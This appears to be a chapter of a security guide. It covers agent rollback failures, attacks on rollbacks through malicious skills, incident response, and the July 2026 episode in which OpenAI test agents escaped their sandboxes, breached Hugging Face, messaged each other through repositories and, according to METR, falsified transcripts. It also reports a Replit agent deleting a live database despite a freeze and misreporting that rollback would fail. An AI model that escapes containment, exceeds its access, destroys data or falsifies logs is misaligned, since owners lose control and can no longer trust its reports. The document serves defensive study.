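A checkpoint may omit something the agent relies on. In a demonstration on Hermes, Wu and colleagues had the agent remove malware from a code repository, scan the cleaned files and record that they had passed. A malicious skill then made the release fail by sending the agent to look for a file that did not exist, and recommended a rollback. The rollback restored the infected files but left the scan result in the agent's records, and the agent released the malware as verified.

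The checkpoint may also contain all the relevant parts, but from different moments. For example, an agent fixes a vulnerable file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. A rollback then restores the conversation from after the tests and the file from before the fix, and the agent submits the vulnerable file without testing it again. Cline allows such a mixture by design, since users can restore files and conversation separately. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, restores both together so that the conversation matches the files. Google's Gemini CLI lets users revert the code alone, but according to its documentation, they may then need to tell the model that the files have changed.

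In other cases the restored state is consistent, but the outside world has changed. An agent might save a list of current employees who should receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves and the owner then rolls the agent back, the agent will use the old list and send documents to a former employee. Wu and colleagues exploited a similar mismatch in Cline. The agent had created a forwarding rule on a test mailbox and then selected a real mailbox for a harmless check. When the researchers restored the conversation to the point before the rule, the agent created the rule again. The mail service applied it to the real mailbox, which was still selected, so real mail went to the forwarding address.

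Repeating a step can also produce a different result. Suppose a release process runs a random selection of tests, finds a defect and crashes before recording it. After a rollback, the process selects different tests and the build passes. Someone who can trigger rollbacks can repeat them until the build passes. If each selection has a 90 per cent chance of catching the defect, the faulty build has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

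A rollback can erase the agent's record of something it has done in the outside world. For example, an agent might create a new cloud key and crash before recording the key's ID. After the rollback, it creates and manages a second key, while the first stays active because nobody knows to revoke it. The agent may also repeat an action, such as a payment, because its restored records list that action as not yet done.

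### How often the failures occur

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 executions in total. Of these tasks, 241 came from TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database work and a simulated household. In each execution, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function and repeated the later steps. AI agents searched the records for failures, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. The table shows the percentage of each system's 347 executions that had a failure, calculated from the published counts.

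| System | Missing state | Parts from different moments | Outside world changed | Different result on repetition | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

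The results mostly follow from the systems' recovery boundaries. LangGraph and CrewAI, a similar framework, do not save files, so they nearly always fail to restore something. Hermes and Cline save files but often restore them to a different point than the conversation. E2B avoids both problems by capturing the sandbox at a single moment, but half of its executions still went differently the second time.

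The systems save checkpoints at different times, so, as the researchers point out, these figures are not a security ranking. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call, which many developers would not do. They also counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task, so the table includes many ordinary errors. Still, when they used malicious skills to build attacks on 30 of the failures, all 30 attacks worked. The low rate of forgotten external effects reflects the benchmarks, in which agents rarely use outside services, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for an agent that pays invoices.

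One cause is easy to remove. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on context, most often "now" and "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. Saving the actual time, file version or account name instead avoids this.

### A $500 payment made twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to send $500 to Bob. The bank guards against accidental repeats by requiring a unique reference number with each transfer and ignoring any number it has already processed. The agent generates a number and the transfer goes through. The agent then asks a service to confirm receipt, but Bob controls that service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new reference number, so the bank treats the request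 as a new transfer, and Bob has now received $1,000. He can repeat the attack for another $500 each time, and every payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

An ordinary program would make the same mistake if it picked a random reference number after the checkpoint, although Zheng and colleagues blame the unpredictability of language models. A language model can word a request differently each time, even at its most deterministic setting. This makes the mistake harder to avoid, because the amount, the recipient or the choice of tool can change along with the number.

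To test the attack, the researchers ran Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B against simulated services, including a bank. The agent duplicated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials with one model are a small sample, and a true duplication rate of about 70 per cent could still produce ten out of ten. But the contrast with the control trials is strong evidence that the restore caused the duplicates.

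A rollback can also restore a permission the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. The agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then rolls the agent back to the moment after the approval, when the token was still unused, and has it delete another customer's data. In the experiment, a server that checked only the token's digital signature accepted the reused approval in both trials. A server that kept a record of used tokens rejected every reuse. Because a token's signature remains valid after use, the first server's result follows from its design, even though two trials are too few to estimate a rate.

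Real products have had related problems. Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of repeated or stale actions across 12 agent frameworks, though not all involved a rollback. Six of the reports were for OpenClaw, including an advisory about duplicate processing of Nextcloud Talk messages. A user of HashiCorp Vault, the secrets manager, reported that a single-use token reappeared after a snapshot was restored and that nobody could revoke it.

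### The output commit problem

This difficulty is much older than language models. Zheng and colleagues trace it to the output commit problem and cite *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems*, a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. A group of computers can recover from a crash by returning to saved states and replaying the messages between them, but they cannot undo what they have sent to the outside world, such as banknotes paid out by a cash machine. The system therefore has to hold each output until it has saved enough information to guarantee that no later recovery will undo the state that produced it.

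Saving the record before acting can also cause errors. If an agent records a payment as done and crashes before sending it, the restored agent skips the payment. If it pays first and crashes before recording it, the restored agent pays again. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first, so changing the order did not solve the problem. The researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment, so the high rates are unsurprising and do not measure how often agents crash there.

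### Preventing repeated actions

The platform can close the gap by saving each request before sending it, provided the outside service recognises repeats. A request is idempotent if it has the same effect however many times the service receives it. In the payment example, the platform would generate the reference number, save it with the full request, and only then contact the bank. After a crash, it would resend the saved request with the same number, and the bank would return the original result. The platform has to generate and reuse the number itself because the model may write a new one. It could also derive the number from the approval, so that one approval can never result in two transfers. Many services that agents use do not support such numbers.

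ACRFence is a design for cases where the model writes the request again after a rollback. A proxy between the agent and its tools would record every irreversible call in an effect log, which a rollback would not erase. When a restored agent makes a call, a second language model would compare it with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times but not the amount or the recipient. If the two calls mean the same thing, the proxy would return the recorded response without repeating the action, which Zheng and colleagues call a replay. If they differ, it would block the call until someone explicitly starts a fork, a new branch of the agent's work. It would also warn the agent when a credential has already served its purpose.

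Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but did not build ACRFence, so nobody knows how well it works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a comparison of recovery systems, still lists it as a prototype. The model that compares calls could misjudge one, and an attacker might try to deceive the model. Treating a genuine second $500 payment to the same supplier as a repeat would also be a serious error.

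For single-use approvals, the service should keep its own record of used tokens outside the agent's recovery boundary, so that rolling back the agent cannot make a used token valid again. The record itself must not be rolled back either. That seems to be what happened with Vault's snapshot.

Some actions can be cancelled by a later one, called a compensating action, such as refunding a payment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that sends every tool call that changes an outside service through a proxy, which records how to reverse it. On a rollback, the proxy applies the reversals from latest to earliest, then restores the sandbox from a snapshot. The order matters because if an agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the proxy has to remove the file before the folder. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal assistants, does something similar. If one reversal fails,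 it reports the failure and continues with the others. It keeps its records of how to reverse actions in limited memory and discards some when that fills up, so it cannot undo everything from a long task.

Compensation restores a similar state, not the same one. A refund returns the money but perhaps not the fee, and someone who receives a correction by email still remembers the first email. Compensation can also fail, for example if whoever received a payment has already spent it.

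Delaying an action leaves time to cancel it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, a software hosting company, says that Railway waits 48 hours before carrying out a user's request to delete a project. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that used Railway. According to Tom's Hardware, deletions requested through Railway's API had taken effect immediately, and Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to them. Railway also recovered the data. Delays suit deletions and outgoing mail better than purchases whose results the agent needs before it can continue, and they help only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

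Even with these remedies, an owner who rolls back an agent should compare its restored records with what happened at the bank, the mail service and elsewhere. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that none of the systems it examined makes this comparison unnecessary. Google's kit helps because it keeps the rolled-back requests in its log, although the model no longer receives them.

### Two destructive errors

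In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, an online software development platform, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, although he had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work", but Fortune describes the recovery as manual.

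Rollback could repair the damage because it covered the database. The Stack found that Replit had already documented this, and that Lemkin had relied on the agent's answer. An agent's account of its own platform is a poor basis for deciding whether data are lost. It is safer to read the documentation and practise a restore before one is needed. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore development databases from checkpoints and live databases to a chosen point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

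Rolling back the agent could not repair an error by Lobstar Wilde, which traded cryptocurrency and talked to people on social media. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its developer Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes how a stranger asked the agent in February 2026 for about $320 to treat a sick uncle. The agent bought about $300 of a token to give away, looked at its balance and sent everything in the wallet. It had forgotten that it already owned five per cent of the token's total supply, a gift from the token's creator. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000.

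The error began with an incomplete recovery. SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the agent had crashed before it could save its recent conversation to memory. After the restart it had its notes and identity files but no record of the earlier gift. A better checkpoint might therefore have prevented the mistake. But once the transfer was on the blockchain, restoring the agent's memory could not return the tokens, and only the recipient could have sent them back. A limit on the size of each transfer, enforced outside the agent, would have reduced the loss to a few hundred dollars.

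Deleted files may also be unrecoverable if no intact copy exists. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server and destroyed months of work.

### Whether the checkpoint itself is safe

A checkpoint from before the visible damage may already contain its cause. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory during one ordinary session and have it take effect much later. Suppose a stranger's email leads the invoice agent to note on Monday that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent pays the false account on Friday. Restoring Thursday's checkpoint doesn't fix the problem, because that checkpoint already contains the false note.

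Going back to Sunday removes the note but also a week of legitimate work. The note may also come back, since the email is still in the mailbox and the agent may read it again. The owner has to remove the email or block its sender before restarting the agent.

A platform can make this easier by recording when the agent wrote each memory and which source it came from. The owner could then delete the false note and everything derived from it, and keep the rest. This is harder if the agent has since condensed its memory, because a summary may repeat the false account number without naming the email it came from. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that most focus on storing and retrieving information. They describe rollback as "the rarest capability".

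Some systems deliberately carry information across a rollback. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so that the agent does not repeat a failed approach. The memory is useful after an ordinary mistake, but after a prompt injection it could carry the planted instruction into the restored state, so it is safer for the owner to leave it out.

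Restoring an older checkpoint can also bring back old software. E2B warns that a snapshot "captures whatever state exists at that moment", which includes every flaw in the installed programs. For example, a machine snapshot of OpenClaw from 28 January 2026 would bring back the control-page flaw CVE-2026-25253, because the fixed version came out two days later. It would also bring back old settings, such as a plugin or allowlist entry the owner has since removed, and perhaps a credential that has since been replaced.

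Such a machine should therefore start without a network connection and receive current software and settings before it goes back online. If the snapshot includes memory, the old version keeps running even after its files are replaced, so the owner also has to restart the software. LangGraph's and Cline's checkpoints avoid most of this problem because they do not contain the platform. A restored project folder can still list outdated packages, which the agent may then install.

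E2B also offers templates, which build a sandbox from a written definition instead of copying a running one. An owner can update the definition, build a clean sandbox with current software, and copy in only the data the agent needs. Unlike a snapshot, a template does not resume half-finished work, and it still reproduces old flaws if its definition specifies old software versions.

The decision to roll back is hardest when the update itself is the problem, because returning to the previous version makes the agent work again but reopens any flaws the update fixed. A platform could refuse to go below a minimum version, but this might leave the owner with no working agent. OpenClaw's long-term support version avoids this choice for some flaws, because owners who run it get fixes without moving to the regular version.

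## Stopping and repairing a live compromise

The agent's owner has to end the attacker's access before repairing anything. A patch closes the flaw the attacker used, and a rollback undoes some of the damage, but neither stops an attacker who already has the agent's keys from using them.

### The order of work

1. Confirm that something is wrong, but don't wait for a full explanation. The owner can restart an agent stopped by mistake but can't take back a stolen file.
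2. Stop the agent from outside, ideally by pausing its virtual machine, which preserves the contents of memory. A manipulated model may ignore a request in the chat to stop.
3. Cut the machine's network connection, because programs the agent started can keep running without it.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials from a different device. The attacker may have copies that work from anywhere.
5. Copy the logs and the disk before changing anything on the machine.
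6. Rebuild the machine from a trusted image, meaning a copy of the system from before the compromise or a fresh installation from official sources. An attacker with shell access can hide a program almost anywhere.
7. Install patches and remove the cause, such as a malicious skill, before the machine goes back online. An older image lacks recent patches, so this step has to follow the rebuild.
8. Restore data, but not old programs or settings, and issue new credentials.
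9. Watch for the attacker's return, including attempts to use the old credentials.

Two people can do steps 2 to 4 at the same time. Revoking old keys doesn't have to wait for the network cut, but new keys should stay off the machine until the rebuild is complete, because any malware still on it would copy them.

If the owner of a compromised agent patches it first, the attacker still has the stolen keys and any accounts they created. The update may also overwrite evidence, and the owner may stop investigating because the agent looks repaired. Patching first makes sense for other machines that have the same flaw but show no sign of an attack.

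Restoring data before cutting off the attacker's access lets the attacker steal or change the clean copy. It can also erase the records of what happened, and restoring a checkpoint made after the compromise may bring back the attacker's instructions.

### A small firm with a malicious skill

Suppose a five-person architecture firm runs an invoice agent without a sandbox on an office computer. On Monday at 09:00 an employee installs a skill that converts currencies. On Thursday afternoon a client phones to ask why the firm's bank details have changed. The skill had led the agent to send the firm's keys to an outside server, and a thief has been writing to clients from the firm's mailbox.

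The firm pauses the agent, unplugs the network cable and continues on a laptop that never ran the agent. The agent had the employee's full access, so the firm has to assume the thief copied everything the employee's account could read. It secures the mailbox first, because whoever controls the mailbox can reset the passwords of other accounts.

| What the agent could reach | What the firm does |
|---|---|
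| Mailbox | Withdraws the agent's access, changes the password, ends all sessions and deletes unfamiliar forwarding rules |
| Bank and accounting software | Revokes access and asks the bank to stop pending payments |
| Model provider's key | Revokes it and checks the bill for unfamiliar use |
| Gateway token and chat logins | Revokes them and creates new ones after the rebuild |
| Passwords and sessions in the browser | Changes the passwords and logs out everywhere |
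| Skills and other plugins | Discards them all and reinstalls only those it has reviewed |
| Agent's settings and scheduled tasks | Discards them and writes new ones |
| Agent's memory | Discards everything written since Monday at 09:00 and reads older notes before keeping them |
| Transcripts | Keeps a copy for the investigation but does not load it into the new agent |
| Invoices | Restores Sunday's backup, collects later invoices again and confirms changed bank details by phone |

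Deleting the skill's folder would not be enough, because a skill can change settings outside that folder, as project-init did. A thief can also create a new key or user account at an online service, and these will still work after the firm rebuilds its computer. The firm therefore has to check the keys, users and rules at each service and remove any that nobody can explain.

Some of the damage is permanent. The firm can't recall the forged emails or retrieve every copy of its clients' documents, and it loses more than three days of the agent's notes. The bank may recover a payment if the firm calls early enough. Clients need a warning in any case, because the thief can use genuine invoices to write convincing false ones.

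### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented emergency of this kind happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The models escaped their isolated environments through previously unknown flaws in an internal service the environments shared. They then looked for material at Hugging Face that would help them pass the test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part.

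The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's findings. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service. An alert follows, but responders let the tests continue |
| 4–7 July | The service fails. OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds and patches the service, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
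| 9 July | Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions begins, with activity outside its own systems |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Agents have administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers managed together |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' network access, and the last recorded action follows at 14:14 |
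| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and that a combination of signals revealed the attack. It dates the detection to the week of Monday 13 July, so the agents probably operated undetected for most of the preceding weekend. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools had produced warnings, but Hugging Face did not give them high enough priority or connect them during the attack.

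OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face until a week after their last recorded action there. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

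### OpenAI's first repair

OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July was competent but still failed. The company took the shared service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

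The repair had removed one way out, but new agents could still reach the shared service, and some had impossible tasks that gave them reason to look for another. Agents had also been using the service to leave messages for one another. The incident response managers did not yet know how important those messages were, so they restarted the tests without understanding what had happened.

A stolen key later made another repair necessary. On 13 July, agents copied the key that the service used to sign administrator tokens. OpenAI did not notice, so the key remained valid. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material left over from the theft and used it to make themselves administrators again. Patching the flaw behind the original theft would not have stopped them, because they no longer needed that flaw.

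No patch existed for the flaws in the shared service when agents first used them, so faster patching could not have prevented the escape. It might have helped on 19 July, when agents took over a machine through a Linux flaw that was already public. At Hugging Face, the weaknesses included overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials, which the company itself had to correct.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident's cause was poor security operations more than a new AI capability. OpenAI had let agents that were good at exploiting software use a shared service with a network connection. The missed alert of 27 June supports this view, since responders traced it to test agents misusing the service but advised that the tests need not stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The argument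 is less convincing for Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests but had to deal with agents working at high speed through a weekend.

### How fast the agents worked

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day, 11 July, had 7,677, an average of one every 11 seconds. Reviewing all 17,613 at one minute each would take a person about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Many of the actions took place in another company's sandbox, so Hugging Face could not have observed them all as they happened.

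Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They did this between Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning, when many companies have few people on duty. If an owner checks an agent's log once a day, an entire attack like this could happen between checks.

How quickly responders act on an alert also matters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running their container and created an administrator account. They reached the secrets by 14:43, so pausing the tests within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented all three.

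### Where detection and containment worked

The response stopped the intrusion, and the damage was smaller than one might expect given the agents' access. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and many credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. According to Hugging Face's account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets.

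Some preventive limits also worked. One agent stole a server's temporary credentials but couldn't read the wider cluster's secrets because the credentials had narrow permissions. At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted software image with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it.

Most of the agents' actions failed, and failed attempts can alert defenders. An attacker's speed can therefore help defenders too, if someone connects the warnings in time. However, Hugging Face found that the few successful attempts were hidden among thousands of failures. Hugging Face assessed the damage itself, and noze noted that no outside forensic investigation had confirmed its assessment. METR examined how the agents behaved rather than the damage.

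### What the two companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised servers and revoked the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

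OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. It then removed the shared service from the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and storage. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding results) for two weeks.

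OpenAI now requires high-risk code in its research environment to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. The company also monitors models' reasoning and actions, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. Staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is building a system to stop tests automatically when nobody responds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the monitoring covered all internal uses of models with tools.

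OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar incident. The rule to pause when in doubt may matter more, since on 27 June OpenAI had detected the activity but did not stop the tests.

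### Logs for an investigation

After a compromise, the owner needs to know what the agent read, changed and sent, and which credentials it could use. The conversation alone cannot show this, because a script can do a great deal after a single tool call. An investigation needs several kinds of record:

- every tool call, with its arguments, result and time, and the agent and user behind it
- approvals and changes to settings, memory and plugins, including each plugin's exact version
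- outgoing connections, and whether a credential broker added a key to them
- programs that started on the machine
- sign-ins and activity at the mail provider, cloud provider and other services

The platform should send copies of its logs to storage where the agent can add records but not edit or delete them, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors received. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both support keeping an independent record.

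Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack partly because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside sandbox they had used as a base and matched them with records from its own servers. Network records also helped it rule out that the agents had copied in bulk an internal database they had read. Most victims can't count on finding the attacker's logs, so their own logs have to be complete enough to reconstruct an attack.

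Searching the logs for stolen keys can miss most of them. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets exposed at Hugging Face, because the agents had disguised their traffic. Revoking only those would have left the rest usable. Revoking every credential the agent could reach is safer, whether or not it appears in the logs.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the records in hours, which it says would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it. A small firm may not have the hardware, but it can decide in advance whom to call. Logs can contain passwords and private messages, so the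 firm should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

### Duties to report

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. It covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, which include software. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

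| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month |

Manufacturers submit these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), the duty to report continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. The duty is not retroactive, and manufacturers need not search old products for exploited flaws, but a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period. The Act's broader security requirements for products apply from December 2027.

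The reporting duties of open-source projects are less settled. The Act has a separate category for stewards, organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use but don't sell it themselves. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in a product's development. TechTarget gives September 2026 as their starting date too, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says they will use the platform "once applicable", which suggests their duty starts later. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw would presumably count as a manufacturer and have to report already.

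If agents exploited the same unknown flaws in JFrog's software today, JFrog would probably have to report them. It is less clear whether a malicious skill would have to be reported. TechTarget's description of a severe incident includes malicious code that enters or runs in a product, but users install skills themselves, and OpenClaw does not treat a plugin's malicious behaviour as a flaw in its software.

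The architecture firm only uses an agent, so it has no duty to report under this Act. But if the thief took clients' personal data, the EU's data protection law generally gives the firm 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A 24-hour warning would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. It mainly helps others who use the same software and may still have time to disconnect it.
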